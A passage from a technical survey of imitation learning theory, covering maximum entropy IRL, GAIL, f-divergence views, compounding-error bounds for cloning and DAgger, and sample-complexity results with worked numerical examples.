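3. The prices form a cost function, and finding the best prices is the same problem as maximum entropy IRL.
4. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set and the entropy is strictly concave, so finding the prices first and the best policy second solves the original problem.

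Maximum entropy IRL is therefore a method of matching occupancies, and the reward is a by-product.

The theorem assumes that a best reward exists, which can fail even in a simple task. If the expert always turns left, a larger w always fits better, so there is no maximum. Limited data causes a bigger problem. In a large task, the demonstrations omit most state-action pairs, and exact matching would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. Practical methods therefore add a penalty ψ on the reward function. Ho and Ermon proved that the learner then solves

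$$\min_{\pi}\;\psi^{*}\big(d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\big)-\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$$

where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ and measures the difference between the occupancies. Choosing a penalty on rewards thus amounts to choosing a discrepancy between behaviours.

If the penalty allows only weighted sums of given features, the learner matches only the expert's feature expectations. For the cleaning robot, maximum entropy IRL picks the most random policy with those expectations. This policy chooses the kitchen, hall or dock independently each minute, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. It has the same occupancy measure as Abbeel and Ng's mixture, so its worst-case gap over all rewards between 0 and 1 per minute is also 6.4 out of 10.

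### How GAIL learns from a classifier

GAIL, short for generative adversarial imitation learning, uses a penalty that turns the discrepancy into the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancies. Ho and Ermon's algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train a classifier D to estimate the probability that a given pair came from the learner and not from the expert.
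3. Use −log D as the reward, and improve the policy with one small step of reinforcement learning.

The best possible classifier is

$$D^{*}(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)+d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}$$

If the expert always turns left at the depot and the learner does so on 80% of mornings, then D* is 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. The rewards are 0.81 and 0, so the next update makes left turns more likely. Once the learner always turns left, D* is 0.5, and the classifier can't do better than guessing.

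Ho and Ermon tested GAIL in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, scoring the expert as 100% and a random policy as 0%. On the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70%, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning never got above 60%. But on the Reacher task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needed about as much simulator interaction as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

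### One family of divergences

KL and Jensen–Shannon both belong to the family of f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) and *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) used f-divergences to put existing imitation algorithms in a single framework. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) gives a version in which minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancies leads to GAIL, and minimising the KL divergence with the learner's occupancy as the first argument leads to adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

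The framework also explains why these methods train a second network. For any function T,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^{*}(T)]$$

where f* is the convex conjugate of f. Both averages can be estimated from samples, so training a network T to make the right-hand side as large as possible gives an estimate of the divergence. The policy then tries to reduce it. GAIL's classifier does the job of T.

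If the learner can match the expert exactly, the same policy minimises every useful divergence in the family. The choice of divergence matters when an exact match is impossible. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left or right with equal probability, and the learner's model can represent only two policies. One always passes on the left. The other goes left, right or straight into the obstacle, each with probability 1/3.

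| Divergence from the expert | Always left | Left, right or straight |
|---|---|---|
| KL, expert first (cloning) | ∞ | 0.41 |
| KL, learner first (AIRL) | 0.69 | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Only the KL with the learner first is lower for the policy that avoids the obstacle. The other three measures are lower for the policy that hits it a third of the time, because always going left omits half of what the expert does. In a similar example from Swamy, a learner trained with KL averages left and right swerves and drives into a tree. None of these measures depends on how bad a collision is. A model that can represent both swerves would avoid the problem under all four.

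These divergences can also be hard to minimise. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) found in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* that reducing them through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability when the demonstrations contained the expert's states but not its actions. They rewrote the objective to reduce the instability, and came closer to the expert than earlier methods on small control tasks. Swamy and colleagues prefer worst-case gaps across a class of functions, partly because these require only ordinary averages. A common way of estimating KL requires the average of an exponential, which is difficult to estimate with few samples.

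Wasserstein methods use such a worst-case gap over functions that change gradually with the state and action. Zhu and colleagues describe one that keeps GAIL's alternating training but replaces the classifier with one of these functions and uses its output as the reward. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning computes the reward without training a second network. It pairs each state and action the learner visits with the nearest unused ones in the demonstrations, and gives a higher reward for a closer match. Earlier matches use up parts of the demonstrations, so the reward for an action depends on what the learner did earlier in the episode.

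Another method labels existing recordings with rewards by matching their states to the expert's, so the learner doesn't have to practise in the environment. Its simplest form ignores the order of states within an episode, so if the states record only position, a robot that drives the expert's route backwards gets a perfect match. Later methods restrict which time steps can be matched.

### Correcting the learner in its own states

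When the expert is deterministic, DAgger's target is the average disagreement between learner and expert in the states the learner visits:

$$\varepsilon=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Pr\big[\pi_h(s)\neq\pi_{E,h}(s)\big]$$

The value gap under the reward for agreeing with the expert is εH, and the trajectory TV is at most this large. A learner that disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of steps in a 100-step task therefore has a trajectory TV of at most 0.1. The algorithm approaches this target indirectly, because it trains on states collected by all its earlier policies as well as the current one.

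Better data on the learner's own states doesn't help if the algorithm compares actions badly. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that dodged trees in many ways. Their version of DAgger learned the average of the expert's actions and crashed into the first tree. A modified version, whose error measure focused on dodging in either direction, flew through the forest.

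### Why a small error can cost a lot

Compounding error starts with a mistake that takes the learner to a state the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the TV between the learner's and expert's actions is at most ε at every step, on average over the expert's states. The bounds from the previous section then give

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})\le H\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta_r(\pi)\le H\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P^{\pi_E},P^{\pi})\le H^2\varepsilon$$

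The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer episode gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and more reward to lose after it. Xu and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work as among the first to show this quadratic growth for cloning. A more careful count roughly halves the bound. By step h the learner has had only h chances to go wrong, so the occupancy distance at that step is at most hε. Summing over all H steps gives H(H+1)ε/2.

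Take a task of 100 steps in which every correct step earns 1, and a single mistake ends all further reward. A learner that makes a mistake with probability 1% at each step deviates from the expert's path in 63% of episodes, as in the earlier example, and its average return is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{100}0.99^h\approx 62.8$$

so it loses about 37 of the expert's 100 points. With such a large error rate, the bound H²ε equals 100 and gives no information. With an error rate of 0.01%, the loss is 0.503, very close to the sharper bound of 0.505. Doubling the episode to 200 steps then raises the loss to 2.0, about four times as much.

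This can happen even when mistakes are reversible. Suppose one correct action would put the learner back on course, but the demonstrations never show that action because the expert never strays. A cloned policy may then stay off course until the end and lose the same 37 points. If it could recover at the next step, and lost only one point per mistake, it would lose 1 point in 100 at a 1% error rate.

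The quadratic growth depends on the error per step staying fixed as episodes get longer. If the trajectory TV stays fixed instead, the bound grows linearly in H, or not at all when the total return is limited to R.

### Quadratic for cloning, linear for GAIL

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning with GAIL in tasks that run forever with a discount factor γ. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the total weight that discounting leaves on future rewards. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 200 when γ is 0.995. If the average KL between actions in the expert's states is at most ε, the cloned policy satisfies

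$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\pi}\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

For GAIL, if a commonly used f-divergence between the occupancies is at most ε, the value gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1−γ). Doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), doubles this bound and quadruples the bound for cloning. Xu and colleagues also give a three-state example in which cloning's quadratic dependence on the horizon is unavoidable.

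The proof in the earlier paper explains the difference. An error in the actions causes an error in the occupancy measure that is up to 1/(1−γ) times larger. That error then causes a loss of value, with another factor of 1/(1−γ). GAIL measures the occupancies directly, so its bound needs only the second factor.

But the two ε measure different things. In the 100-step example, the error in the learner's actions is 0.01 at every step along the expert's path, while the TV between the occupancies averages 0.37 per step, which over 100 steps gives the loss of 37 points. Measuring this learner's error by occupancies would give a linear bound, but the learner would still lose 37 points. GAIL has an advantage only if it can make the occupancies match, which it tries to do by letting the learner practise in the environment. Xu and colleagues say that their bound doesn't make GAIL better overall.

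Both results assume finite sets of states and actions and bounded rewards. The bound for GAIL also assumes that training reduces the divergence as intended, but in practice GAIL's classifier is a neural network that can miss some differences between the expert's behaviour and the learner's. Xu and colleagues found that a richer class of classifiers is needed to make the value gap small, but makes the divergence harder to estimate from limited data.

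### Matching rewards or action values

Swamy and colleagues extended the comparison to algorithms that query the expert. Their approach uses action values. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the average reward from now to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. The value gap can be written in two ways:

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta_r(\pi)&=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi_E}}\big[Q_h^{\pi}(s,\pi_E)-Q_h^{\pi}(s,\pi)\big]\\&=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\big[Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi_E)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,\pi)\big]\end{aligned}$$

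Q(s, π) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π takes. The first line uses the expert's states but assumes the learner acts for the rest of the episode. The second uses the learner's states but assumes the expert takes over after each action.

The learner doesn't know the true action-value function, so it tries to match the expert's average on every function that could be the true one. Alternatively, it can match the expert's average on every possible reward function, as in the worst-case value gap. Swamy and colleagues call these averages moments and prove bounds for each choice. In the table, ε is the largest per-step mismatch that remains on any function in the class, after scaling the functions to a common range. The table omits constant factors.

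| What the learner matches | Examples | What it needs besides demonstrations | Upper bound on the gap | Loss in the worst example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | GAIL, maximum entropy IRL | Environment | εH | εH |
| Action values in the expert's states | Behavioural cloning | Nothing | εH² | εH² |
| Action values in the learner's states | DAgger | Environment and expert | εuH | εH |

The Cliff task, where one mistake leaves the learner stuck for the rest of the episode, accounts for the extra factor of H in the second row. Suppose the learner falls at the first of 100 steps with probability 0.1 and makes no other mistakes on the safe path. In the expert's states, the mismatch is 0.1 at one step and 0 at the other 99, so the average is ε = 0.001. The learner loses about 10 points, which is εH². Someone comparing rewards would also count the 99 steps at the bottom of the cliff, so the average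 mismatch would be ε = 0.1 and the same loss would be εH.

The constant u in the third row measures recoverability, the most that a single action can change the return compared with the expert's usual choice if the expert acts from then on. In Swamy and colleagues' Loop task, the expert can return to the rewarded state in one step, so u is 1. A DAgger policy that disagrees with the expert on 1% of 100 steps therefore loses at most 1 point. In Cliff, even the expert can't climb back up, so u is about H and the bound becomes quadratic again.

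Recoverability depends on the expert and the rewards as well as the environment. A slippery road is more recoverable when the expert driver knows how to correct a skid. But if the reward includes a large penalty for touching the barrier, a skid may greatly reduce the total reward however well the driver corrects it.

Errors can still compound when the learner queries the expert, if the task gives it no way to recover from a mistake. Swamy and colleagues prove that in such tasks a fixed probability κ of choosing the wrong action can cause a loss on the order of κH², whichever method produced the policy. The loss stays proportional to H only if the probability of a mistake shrinks as the episode gets longer.

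Matching rewards has the best error bound when the learner cannot query the expert, but it can require much more computation. In a task with two actions, 20 steps and a different state after every choice, there are over a million possible action sequences. Matching the expert's actions in the states the expert visited requires only 20 choices between two actions.

The worst case also isn't typical. In their 2021 experiments with simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning reached the expert's level given enough demonstrations, which suggests that errors compounded little. On a running task called HalfCheetah, a method that matched rewards reached a high level with far fewer demonstrations.

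### Exponential growth with continuous actions

When actions are continuous, nearly every action a learner takes is slightly wrong, so its performance depends on how small errors affect later states. A system is exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step, apart from a constant factor. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a learner's error can grow exponentially even in such a system.

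Imitation errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert, and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. This result applies to learners whose policies are also smooth and who add the same randomness, if any, in every state. If the best achievable error in the expert's states is ε, the learner's worst-case loss is at least on the order of 1.05ᴴε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth its policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

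The growth comes from not knowing how the environment responds. In the proof, the learner faces one of two environments, each with its own expert, and the state near the resting point has two coordinates. The demonstrations there contain movement only along the second coordinate, where the two experts act identically, so the learner can't tell from them which environment it is in. Elsewhere, the expert's action is hard to learn exactly, and the resulting error pushes the learner along the first coordinate.

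Let a be the strength of the learner's reaction to this push. For one setting of the construction, and a learner that copies the experts along the second coordinate, each step multiplies the error by

- 1.5 + a in the first environment,
- a − 0.875 in the second.

The first expert uses a = −1.5, which removes the error immediately in its own environment but multiplies it by −2.375 in the other. Even with the best compromise, a = −0.3125, the error grows by 19% per step in both environments. A learner that did nothing would be stable in both but wouldn't imitate either expert.

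This result applies to cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning when the learner can't interact with the environment, even if it knows the reward. A learner that knows how the environment responds can avoid the problem by restricting itself to stable policies. If the system isn't stable on its own, the lower bound is worse. It grows as 2ᴴ, a factor of 1,024 in ten steps, and applies to every way of learning from demonstrations alone, including policies with memory.

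Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on their difficult stable system. During training, ordinary cloning's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in operation rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than any learned policy that chose one action at a time. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, did better than ordinary cloning. Carrying out actions in blocks of four or eight, without observing the state in between, helped further and avoided exponential growth in error. During each block the learner doesn't react to its own errors, so the system's stability has time to reduce them.

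Better demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning's loss grows at most in proportion to H if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path, for instance because someone added random disturbances while recording. The result holds for smooth policies that already imitate well in the expert's states, provided the expert keeps the system stable.

### Rounding the actions

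Cao and Xie studied how errors grow when a cloned policy rounds its actions to a finite set of representative ones. They prove that rounding adds at most a constant times H²ε_q to the value gap when the expert randomises and the system is stable. Here H is the episode length and ε_q is the average distance between an expert's action and its rounded version, so doubling the episode length quadruples this bound.

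H² grows much more slowly than an exponential. The bound requires that a small change in state change the learner's action probabilities only slightly, as measured by TV. After drifting slightly off the expert's path, such a learner is likely to take exactly the action it would have taken on the path, and a stable system then brings it back. A smooth deterministic policy changes its action slightly with every drift, which can feed the error back into the system.

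Deterministic experts usually fail this condition, because a tiny change in state changes their exact action. Cao and Xie therefore use a version with a tolerance, which works if the actions are rounded to evenly spaced values. Nearly identical actions may then round to different values, but never to values far apart. If a neural network learns the set of representative actions instead, it can assign very different actions to nearly identical states, even when its average error on the demonstrations is small. Cao and Xie construct a stable task where the learner loses a fixed share of the maximum return for this reason, even with unlimited demonstrations.

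They also propose a method that doesn't need this smoothness. The learner builds a model of how the environment responds to rounded actions, simulates an episode from the real starting state, and carries out the simulated actions without adjusting them as it goes. In stable systems, the contribution from rounding is then proportional to Hε_q instead of H²ε_q. The learner needs a good model, which may be hard to learn for long episodes. Cao and Xie prove that, in the worst case, methods that learn each step's policy from rounded demonstrations up to that step can't do better than linear growth in the rounding error.

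## How many demonstrations each measure requires

The per-step error rate in the previous section's bounds depends on the number of demonstrations, N, and on whether the expert randomises. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the value gap and the trajectory TV both shrink in proportion to 1/N. If the expert randomises, the TV shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The value gap still falls almost as fast as 1/N when averaged over all possible datasets, but usually not for one particular dataset.

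In 2020 Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how small the average value gap can be in tasks with a finite number of states, S. They considered each algorithm's worst task under the three kinds of access described in the first section: demonstrations only, known transitions, and queries to the expert. The table omits constant factors.

| Access | Expert | Gap that some algorithm achieves | Gap that no algorithm can beat in every task |
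|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, or queries | Deterministic | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Known transitions | Deterministic | The smaller of SH^1.5/N and H√(S/N) | SH/N |
| Demonstrations only, or queries | Randomising | SH² log N / N | SH²/N |
| Known transitions | Randomising | SH² log N / N | SH/N |

Querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case, but knowing the transitions does when the expert is deterministic. The number of actions doesn't appear in the table.

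### States that the demonstrations miss

A clone of a deterministic expert makes mistakes only in states that the demonstrations don't include at the same step. If the expert visits a state with probability p at a given step, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1−p)^N, so that state adds at most p(1−p)^N to the average error rate. This product is small for common states, which the demonstrations almost certainly include, and for very rare ones, which the learner hardly ever reaches. It is largest when p is about 1/N, where it equals about 0.37/N. With S states, the error rate is therefore at most 0.37S/N. Errors grow quadratically with the horizon H, so the value gap is of order SH²/N.

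To prove that no algorithm can do better in every task, Rajaraman and colleagues built a task in which many states are about this rare. Suppose a robot handles up to 100 requests in a row. Each request belongs to one of ten rare types, with probability 0.001 each, or to a routine type. The robot chooses between two responses to each request. The right one earns a point and brings the next request, and the wrong one ends the sequence. The expert always responds correctly, but the right response to a type depends on its position in the sequence, so an example at position 12 doesn't help at position 13.

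After 999 demonstrations, any given rare type is still missing from any given position with probability 0.37. The next request is therefore one the learner has no example for with probability 10 × 0.001 × 0.37, or 0.37%. It guesses wrong half the time, which gives an error rate of 0.18% per request. On average over datasets:

- The learner makes a mistake in 17% of episodes, so the trajectory TV is 0.17.
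- It earns 91.2 points out of 100, so the value gap is 8.8.
- If the shift has 200 requests, the gap is 33, almost four times as large.

Being able to query the expert doesn't help in this task. A learner that tries its own responses sometimes ends the shift early and so sees fewer requests. The best it can do is follow the expert's answers, which gives it the same data as demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example showing quadratic growth was weaker in this respect, because a single demonstration there is enough for cloning to match the expert perfectly.

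These are worst-case rates, and the worst task changes with N. With 9,999 demonstrations of the same task, the gap falls to about 0.001 because the learner has seen almost every type at every position. With that many demonstrations, the gap is about 0.92 only in a different task, where each rare type has a probability of one in 10,000. On a fixed task, progress may therefore be much faster than the table suggests once the demonstrations cover the rare states.

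For deterministic experts, Rajaraman and colleagues also bound the value gap for a single dataset. With probability 1−δ, the gap is at most of order SH²/N + √S·H² log(H/δ)/N, which is nearly the same as the guarantee for the average over datasets.

### What known transitions save

A learner that knows the transition probabilities can solve the request task perfectly. It knows which response would end the shift, and no demonstration ends early, so it gives the other one. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, MIMIC-MD, generalises the idea:

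1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Copy the expert wherever the first half shows what the expert did.
3. In the second half, find the episodes that reach a state missing from the first half, and count how often they pass through each state-action pair from then on.
4. Choose actions for the missing states so that the learner's own probabilities for such episodes, computed from the transitions, come as close as possible to these frequencies.

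Ordinary cloning gives no rule for the missing states. Any choice there fits the demonstrations equally well, since the demonstrations never go there.

The improvement comes from having very little left to estimate. With N samples one can estimate a distribution over S outcomes to within a TV of about √(S/N). But MIMIC-MD needs estimates only for episodes that have left the known states, and by step h these have a total probability of at most about Sh/N. The error at step h shrinks accordingly:

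$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Sh}{N}}=\frac{S\sqrt h}{N},\qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{S\sqrt h}{N}\approx\frac{SH^{3/2}}{N}$$

The sum bounds the total of the occupancy distances, and therefore the worst-case value gap.

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that H^1.5 is the best possible dependence on H, which was still an open question in 2020. When tasks can have three or more states, every algorithm loses at least the order of H^1.5/N on some task, with a probability that doesn't shrink as N grows. Their lower bound doesn't include the number of states S, so the best dependence on S remained open. With only two states, MIMIC-MD loses only about H log H/N. They also showed that MIMIC-MD can run in time polynomial in the size of the task.

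The main example has four states. A machine runs normally, but at each step it develops a fault with probability 1/N. When it does, the operator presses a red or a blue button. Red leads to a state that earns 1 at every remaining step, and blue leads to a state that earns nothing. The expert's choice of button may differ from step to step. The learner knows how the machine works but not which state earns the reward, so it can't simply press red.

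With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, about 37 of the expert's 100 choices never appear in the data. Depending on these choices, the expert's value could vary by 0.18. If the expert made each choice in advance by coin flip, most of this uncertainty would cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.017. The sum of H independent errors grows with √H, and each error affects the rewards of all later steps, which adds a factor of H, so the total grows with H^1.5.

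Knowing the transitions doesn't reduce the trajectory TV in this example. At the 37 steps where the data contain no fault, the learner still has to guess which button the expert would press, and its average TV is about 0.002 with or without that knowledge. The transitions help it reach the right states about as often as the expert, which matters for the return, but they contain no information about which button the expert would have pressed.

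If the learner can also assume that the expert is optimal for the true reward, the loss in this example falls to about H/N, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner presses red as often as the expert did in the faults it has seen. Averaged over datasets, it then reaches each state almost exactly as often as the expert, so the average value gap is small. Large gaps are also rare, because no policy can outperform an optimal expert and the gap is therefore never negative. When the transitions are unknown, assuming an optimal expert gives no such advantage in the worst case.

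The 2021 paper also compares imitation with reinforcement learning from rewards, where the best possible worst-case loss after N episodes is √(H³SA/N) for A actions. Ignoring constant factors, reaching a loss of 1 in a task with 12 states, two actions and 100 steps takes 120,000 demonstrations with imitation and 24 million episodes of trial and error with reinforcement learning. Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that a good teacher is worth much more than a reward at each step.

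### When matching the data is worse than copying

A learner that can practise in the environment could match the state-action frequencies in the demonstrations, as GAIL does, instead of copying the expert's actions. In 2022 Swamy and colleagues showed that chance variation in the demonstrations then causes an average value gap of at most order H√(S/N), and that on some tasks with two states the gap is of order H/√N.

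A simplified version of their example has a good room and a bad room. The expert's first action leads to either room with equal probability, and the robot stays there for the remaining 99 steps, earning 1 point per step in the good room. A second action, which the expert never takes, always leads to the bad room. Suppose the expert landed in the bad room in 54 of 100 demonstrations. A learner that matches frequencies will take the second action 8% of the time, because this creates a small mismatch at the first step but removes one at each of the other 99. On average, it earns about 4 points less than the expert. A behavioural clone repeats the expert's action and earns as much as the expert on average.

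Replay estimation, proposed by Swamy and colleagues, uses the simulator to reduce this chance variation. The learner clones the expert, runs the clone many times, and keeps the parts of those runs that stay in states where the expert's action is known. It uses the original demonstrations for everything else, then matches the combined frequencies. In the example, thousands of simulated runs would bring the frequencies close to 50:50. The gap falls to the smaller of H^1.5/N and H/√N, as with MIMIC-MD, but the method also works with neural networks, where it needs only a rough score of how well the clone imitates the expert in each state. It clearly improved results on several simulated control tasks.

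### An expert that flips a coin

Learning the action probabilities of an expert that randomises takes many more demonstrations than learning a single fixed action. Even in a task with one state and one step, the TV between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities shrinks only in proportion to √(A/N), where A is the number of actions and N the number of demonstrations.

Suppose the expert flips a fair coin to choose between left and right, and the learner copies the frequencies in its demonstrations. If 42 of 100 demonstrations went left, the learner goes left with probability 0.42 and its TV from the expert is 0.08. The average TV over all datasets of 100 demonstrations is 0.04. Reducing the average to 0.004 takes 10,000 demonstrations.

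Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. The expert's value is 0.5 and this learner's is 0.42, so the value gap is 0.08. But a dataset with 58 left turns is just as likely, and its gap is −0.08. Averaged over all datasets, the value gap is zero for any N.

Rajaraman and colleagues' rate for randomising experts relies on this kind of cancellation. To prove it, they imagine that the expert draws a long list of actions for each state and step before recording anything, and works through the list as it goes. They then consider three policies:

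- The learner copies the action frequencies in the demonstrations.
- A simpler learner always plays the first action on the list for each state. It knows this action for every state in the data.
- An imaginary learner also knows the first action for the states missing from the data.

The first two learners have the same average value over datasets. The imaginary learner has the same average value as the expert, because the first action on each list is a fresh draw from the expert's policy. The simpler learner and the imaginary one differ only in episodes that reach a missing state. Such episodes have probability at most SH ln N/N, and each loses at most H in total reward. The average gap is therefore at most SH² ln N/N.

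The simpler learner also shows that an average value gap of zero guarantees little. In the coin-flip task, it goes left forever if the first demonstration went left, and right forever otherwise. Its value gap averages zero over datasets after a single demonstration, but the gap is 0.5 for half of all datasets and −0.5 for the other half. Its TV from the expert is always 0.5, however many demonstrations it has.

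Errors that cancel on average across datasets can still be large in a single dataset. For the learner that copies frequencies, the gap is at least 0.05 in 18% of datasets of 100 demonstrations. If the coin flip decides the reward for a whole 100-step episode, with 1 point per step after a left turn, the gap in those datasets is at least 5 points. Foster and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee the average's 1/N rate for a single dataset, even with constant probability.

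### Learning the whole trajectory distribution

Rates that depend on the number of states are no use for camera images or text, where almost every state is new. Foster and colleagues give a rate that depends on the number of candidate policies instead. Suppose the learner has a finite class Π of policies that includes the expert's, and picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. This is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models to predict text. Because the transition probabilities are the same for every policy, the chosen policy also makes the recorded trajectories most likely.

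Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between a candidate's and the expert's trajectory distributions, without the factor of one half in the earlier definition. The learner can pick a wrong candidate only if it explains the demonstrations at least as well as the expert's own policy does. By Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of the likelihood ratio, the probability of this is

$$\Pr\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P^{\pi}(\tau_i)}{P^{\pi_E}(\tau_i)}\ge 1\right]\le\left(\sum_{\tau}\sqrt{P^{\pi}(\tau)P^{\pi_E}(\tau)}\right)^{N}=\left(1-\frac{D^2}{2}\right)^{N}\le e^{-ND^2/2}$$

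With 1,000 demonstrations, a candidate at D² = 0.02 does this with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If there are 1,000 candidates, the chance that any of those at least this far from the expert succeeds is at most 4.5%. In general, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$D^2\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula, and it holds whether or not the expert randomises.

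For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues then prove that the value gap is at most 4R·D², where R is the largest possible return. The gap is at most R times ρ, the probability of at least one disagreement in an episode, and ρ is at most 4D². Because ρ is symmetric, the bound needs no extra factor of H. (Here ρ is also the trajectory TV, so the earlier inequality for deterministic experts reduces the constant from 4 to 1.)

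Guaranteeing the same TV takes many more demonstrations if the expert randomises. When D² = 0.02, the trajectory TV is at most 0.02 for a deterministic expert and at most √0.02, or about 0.14, for one that randomises. Lowering the second bound to 0.02 takes 50 times as many demonstrations.

The value gap for a randomising expert depends on how much its random choices matter for the return. Foster and colleagues measure this by

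$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\big(V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h)-Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big]$$

where Q is the value of the action the expert happened to take, and V is the average over the actions it might have taken. The gap is at most √(6σ²D²), plus a term of order R·D² apart from logarithms. In the coin-flip task σ is 0.5, and σ/√N is 0.05 for 100 demonstrations, which is exactly the standard deviation of the value gap. For a deterministic expert σ is 0, so only the faster term remains.

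σ can also be 0 for an expert that randomises. The delivery robot that turns left on 70% of mornings chooses between two equally good streets, so its choice has no effect on the return. A learner that copies its frequencies from 100 demonstrations has an average TV of about 0.04, but no value gap. Someone who cares only about deliveries doesn't need the extra demonstrations that would reduce this TV, while someone who cares which street the robot uses does.

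### Sharing experience between steps

The number of candidate policies can itself depend on H. With 12 states and two actions, there are 2¹² deterministic policies that act the same way at every step, and log|Π| is 8.3. If the policy may differ at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹²⁰⁰ policies, and log|Π| is 832. When the reward at each step can be up to 1, the value gap then grows as H² again, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' results.

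In the request task, the learner had to learn the right response separately for each position. If each type had the same right response at every position, the learner could learn a single rule from all 99,900 examples in the 999 demonstrations. Each rare type would appear about 100 times, and the learner would almost certainly make no mistakes. Foster and colleagues call this use of one rule at every step parameter sharing. They note that almost all practical imitation learning uses it, because one neural network chooses the actions throughout.

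Even with sharing, the value gap from imitating a deterministic expert can't in general shrink faster than H/N. Suppose a robot has a 1/N chance of starting in a rare state, where it stays for the whole episode. About 37% of the time, no demonstration starts there, so the learner has to guess and may be wrong at every step. The limit holds even when the learner can query the expert, knows the transitions, and could recover from any mistake in one step.

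For randomising experts the corresponding limit is H/√N. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.55 or 0.45, and the reward may favour either side throughout the episode. After 100 demonstrations, a learner often can't determine which side the expert chooses more often. A policy that goes left half the time then loses 5% of the return whenever the expert more often chooses the side the reward favours. If no single action changes the expert's expected future return by more than a constant, σ and the leading term of the gap grow only as √H.

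The bounds are also nearly tight for each pair of policies. For any learner and expert, Foster and colleagues construct a reward under which the gap is at least R·D²/6. The reward comes at the end of the episode and equals R times the probability an ideal classifier would assign to the trajectory being the expert's. This reward depends on the whole trajectory, and they leave open whether the bounds can be improved in a particular environment if rewards may depend only on the current state and action. That restriction makes no difference for language models, because the state already contains all the text so far.

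### When queries help after all

Querying the expert can still help in some tasks. If the policy shares no parameters across steps and mistakes are easy to correct, DAgger replaces the factor R in the bound with the recoverability constant u, which is the largest loss in value that a single mistake can cause when the expert takes over afterwards.

Foster and colleagues also give an example where queries make it unnecessary to match the expert's behaviour. At the first step there are 1,000 possible actions, and the expert picks at random from the 500 that lead to a safe state, where every action earns 1. The other 500 lead to a second state, where only one of two actions earns 1. The expert knows which one, but never visits that state in its demonstrations.

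A learner that can query the expert tries random first actions until it reaches the second state, which happens within ten episodes with 99.9% probability. It asks the expert what to do there, and from then on it earns 1 whatever its first action is. Its value gap is zero, while the total variation distance between its first-action distribution and the expert's is 0.5. A learner with only demonstrations has to find out which 500 actions are safe. If it must choose one of the candidate expert policies, this takes a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of actions. The number of queries needed for a zero value gap does not depend on the number of actions.

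### Walker2d and BeamRider

In 2024, Foster and colleagues tested whether longer episodes need no extra demonstrations by training imitators on episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and the Atari game BeamRider. They made the experts deterministic and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average return was 1 at every episode length. The imitator used the same type of neural network as the expert but started from random weights.

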